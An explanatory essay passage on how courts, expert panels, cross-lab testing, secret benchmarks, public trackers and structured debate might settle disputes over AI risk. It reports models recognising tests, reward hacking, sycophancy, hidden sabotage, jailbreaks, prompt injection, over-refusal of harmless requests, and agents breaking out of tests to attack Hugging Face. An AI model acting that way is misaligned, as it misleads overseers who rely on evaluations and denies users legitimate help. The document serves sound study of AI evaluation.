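In most civil cases, the side with the burden of proof has to show that its account is more likely than not. This standard suits questions about the past, such as whether OpenAI ignored a warning, but is a poor fit for predicting whether a model will cause a catastrophe. Two people who put the probability at 1% and 25% would both have to say that it probably will not, although they may disagree completely about whether to release the model.

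Negligence law can account for small probabilities. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the US judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The same comparison can justify delaying a release that will probably be harmless. However, negligence cases usually begin after someone has been hurt, when the court can see the loss and has to estimate only how foreseeable it was. Before a first catastrophe, a judge would have to estimate the size of the loss as well.

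A court may decide California's case against OpenAI without settling whether the company's models are dangerous. California could win by proving that OpenAI misled the public about particular incidents, without proving that its models might cause a disaster. OpenAI could win on a point of law, in which case the court might never test the evidence.

Cases also often settle. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with most of her claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death. If OpenAI settles with the states, it may have to pay them and change its products, but many of the documents and sworn answers could remain confidential.

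## Can expert panels, repeated tests and structured debate produce agreement?

Expert panels, repeated tests and structured debates cannot impose an answer as a court or regulator can, so they can end a dispute only by persuading people. They have been most useful for settling narrow questions, such as whether a score can be reproduced, and for showing how weak much of the evidence is. People with opposite views of catastrophic risk still disagreed widely after spending eight weeks examining each other's reasons.

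### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific assessment of general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is the second full edition of that assessment. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leads a team of more than 30 writers. Outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to government-nominated advisers, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept.

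Governments can comment on the report by Bengio and colleagues but cannot veto it. The member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) approve its summaries line by line. That makes the IPCC slower and more cautious, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it later. The report by Bengio and colleagues had advisers from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). China nominated one adviser. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, is not among the 29 countries, although many of the writers work there.

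The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The second edition says more mildly that they differ on some points, and adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any other contributor or any government. These statements do not show how many contributors would reject a particular sentence.

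The writers instead record disagreement subject by subject. On employment, for example, they report that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost, while others think automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. On progress up to 2030, they present four OECD scenarios, from stagnation to acceleration. This wide range reflects the uncertainty, but people who expect progress to stall and people who expect it to accelerate can both cite it.

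Bengio and colleagues are much firmer about the quality of test evidence. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. They also conclude that reliable testing has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

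They add that developers know things about their models that outsiders do not, including what went wrong in training and how the models did on internal tests. A panel that works from published research cannot get this information. Its members can agree that the public evidence is inadequate, but they cannot say whether the evidence Anthropic showed METR and then redacted would have changed their minds.

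### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly chose 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. SpaceDaily reports that the panel aims to do for AI what the IPCC does for climate change.

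The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document where scientists agree and disagree, without recommending policies. Each year it presents an assessment to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and others. Its first output, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), came out on July 1, a few days before the first Dialogue in Geneva. According to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, the report's main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

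Bengio and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in February, but the second warning adds less than one from an unconnected group would, because the same person helps to lead both efforts and both groups draw on much of the same research. Their scopes differ, though. Bengio and colleagues covered only risks at the frontier of AI, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel, which also assesses AI's benefits and its wider effects on society.

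### Do consensus reports come too late?

The main objection to these reports is that AI changes faster than committees can write. According to the February report, which used evidence from before December 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's corrected estimate for GPT-5.4, which was released after that cut-off, was about six hours, though the two figures may not assume the same reliability.

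The February authors also wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests and attacked Hugging Face. The authors meant systems that nobody has a clear way to bring back under control, and people did stop these agents, so the attack does not refute their statement. But California's attorney general calls the attack a "loss of control", and a text written before it is little help in judging his claim.

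Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The UN is trying to keep up with AI by publishing more often. Its panel reports annually, and Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says this schedule is designed to make the panel "considerably agile". AI capabilities change from month to month, so a year is still a long gap, but the panel also plans to update its preliminary report during the year and issue short briefs on new developments.

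Some findings in consensus reports last longer than others. Statements about what the best model can do may be wrong within months. The warning that models can recognise tests became more relevant during 2026, as investigators tried to work out whether newer models had improved or had only recognised that they were being tested. Consensus reports are therefore a better guide to how much to trust a type of test than to how dangerous the latest model is.

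### Two rivals test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models, and each switched off some of its safety filters for the other. Both published their results on August 27, even though Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month over a possible breach of its terms of use, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*.

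*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. An agent built on Claude held long simulated conversations with the models to try to draw out bad behaviour. Claude then scored about 1,250 conversations, usually with the tested model's identity hidden.

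Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic expected to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. But o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of the conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

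OpenAI (2025) found that the two Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. On a test of factual questions, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 misbehaved least.

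Anthropic and OpenAI both reported strengths in each other's models. Anthropic had a commercial reason to find fault with o3, so its praise is more convincing than the same praise from OpenAI would have been. But each company knew that the other was about to publish findings about its models, which may have encouraged politeness.

The comparisons between models are less reliable. Anthropic's main test software suited Claude but made OpenAI's models request tools in an unfamiliar text format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations. The Claude models succeeded far more often at hidden sabotage in SHADE-Arena, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own software, which discarded a model's private reasoning between steps and so may have handicapped OpenAI's models. One of OpenAI's tests could favor Claude, because people had written the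 prompts to exploit weaknesses in particular models, and replaying them on Claude could miss weaknesses that only Claude had.

Anthropic's results also depended on its method. In the main set of conversations, o3 resisted misuse well, but it did no better than the Claude models when a second auditing agent investigated each model 50 times without a list of scenarios.

By the time the companies published, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which neither had tested for the exercise. Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. They thought publishing tests for anyone to use would be easier to do on a large scale.

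### Common methods and hidden questions

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on methods in advance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network of government institutes finished its first guidance for third-party evaluators around the time of a meeting in Seoul.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes between how evaluators grade answers and how they obtain them. Grading should be the same for every model, but identical prompts are not always fair, because a prompt that suits one model, such as one using Anthropic's text format for tools, may reveal little about what another can do.

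Under the guidance, evaluators also divide their questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves, roughly 70% to 80% for improving the prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. If evaluators improved the prompts and measured the score on the same questions, the prompts could end up working only on those questions.

Evaluators should record which company hosted the model, along with the model version and settings. Two companies can offer the same model with materially different abilities, for instance if one compresses it to save computing power. If a score differs substantially from the developer's, the evaluator should check for a problem like this before concluding that either party is wrong.

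The guidance covers automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out how to interpret the results, as well as tests of agents, behaviour, safeguards and uplift, which have produced many of the most serious disputes. The network plans to work on agents next.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, is trying to remove a different source of doubt, which arises when developers can see test data. Under a programme it announced on July 27, 2026, developers can submit models for testing on data that NIST keeps secret, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. If NIST had held the FrontierMath problems and solutions this way, there would have been no doubt about whether OpenAI had benefited from seeing them.

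Participation is voluntary. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, not weapons or deception. NIST has warned that results on so few tests may not predict performance elsewhere, and that publishing them does not mean the government has approved a product.

### Gray Swan's public tracker

Gray Swan, a security company founded by two Carnegie Mellon professors, runs a public Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 indicators. It pays for the public assessments itself and controls what it publishes, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. One indicator is reward hacking, in which a model cheats to pass a check instead of doing the task. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to do this.

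OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Even the lowest rate is not negligible, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day, according to Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At 0.8%, an agent with 100 chances a day would cheat at least once on about 55% of days.

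The models rank differently depending on the indicator. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading, with attacks succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. A company could truthfully advertise its model as the safest on one indicator and leave out the other.

Gray Swan can run these tests without an invitation from developers, but it has other ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the original maker of Grok, among Gray Swan's clients. It also reports that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. These ties are a reason to examine OpenAI's first place more closely, although the poor results for Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash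 show that being a client did not guarantee a good score. The best check would be a run of the same scenarios by someone without these ties.

### What repetition can settle

Repeating a test is a good way to check whether a result was due to chance, a software fault or an unusual set-up. Suppose one evaluator sees a model cheat in 10 of 100 attempts and another sees it cheat in 4 of 100. If the true rate were the same for both, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten. If each evaluator had run 1,000 attempts and seen the same percentages, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and they could start comparing their settings to find the cause.

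Repeated tests can produce agreement only if they use the same version of the model. Developers often replace models within months, and outsiders usually cannot test an old one unless the developer has preserved it or, as with DeepSeek's models, anyone can download it.

Nobody can repeat a test on a private model without the developer's permission. If Anthropic gave a second evaluator access to its unreleased models, for example, the evaluator might settle whether the models' scores are right, but not how much of the improvement was due to AI.

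Repeating a test also cannot show that it measures the right thing. Ten evaluators who use the same flawed questions will agree with one another and all be misled. Even a perfectly reproducible score does not settle who bears the burden of proof.

### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied why informed people disagree so much about the danger of AI. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what divides them and what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

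The participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

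| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

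The gap on the main question narrowed by about a fifth, but the debate may have contributed little to this. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well, since each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately.

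Nearly everyone expected very powerful AI this century, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals.

#### Questions that might change minds

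The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts the most and would mostly be known by 2030. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, this person would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and if not, would raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 25%, so the person has no reason to change the forecast before knowing the answer. The further apart the two estimates are, the more the person would learn from the answer.

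One of the best cruxes was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would persuade them more than any theory, and concerned participants said several more years without one would make them less worried. Yet learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%.

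The most informative questions for the concerned participants were mostly about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were not very informative for either group, so rising benchmark scores alone would probably do little to bring them closer to agreement. Whether their own peers would change their minds was a highly informative question for both groups.

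The study had 22 participants, too few to show how most experts would respond to such a debate. Most sceptics were general forecasters, while all the concerned participants were specialists, so it is hard to tell whether the groups disagreed because of what they knew about AI or because of how they made predictions.

Some of the sceptics still considered the risk unacceptable. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response, because both were far too high. People who agree on that can support the same precaution without agreeing on the probability.

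#### What has happened since

Most of the questions will not have a final answer until 2030. The events of 2026 bear most directly on the METR question. The Hugging Face attack, which METR documented, is the sort of real demonstration the sceptics had asked for, but it does not clearly answer the question, because breaking into computers is different from being able to copy oneself and avoid shutdown. If an evaluator did find that ability, the sceptics might change their views by more than the 5% suggests, because that figure is an average that includes the case in which nobody finds it.

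The answers in 2030 will show which group better predicted the years up to then. The institute leaves open how much that should increase trust in that group's predictions about 2100.
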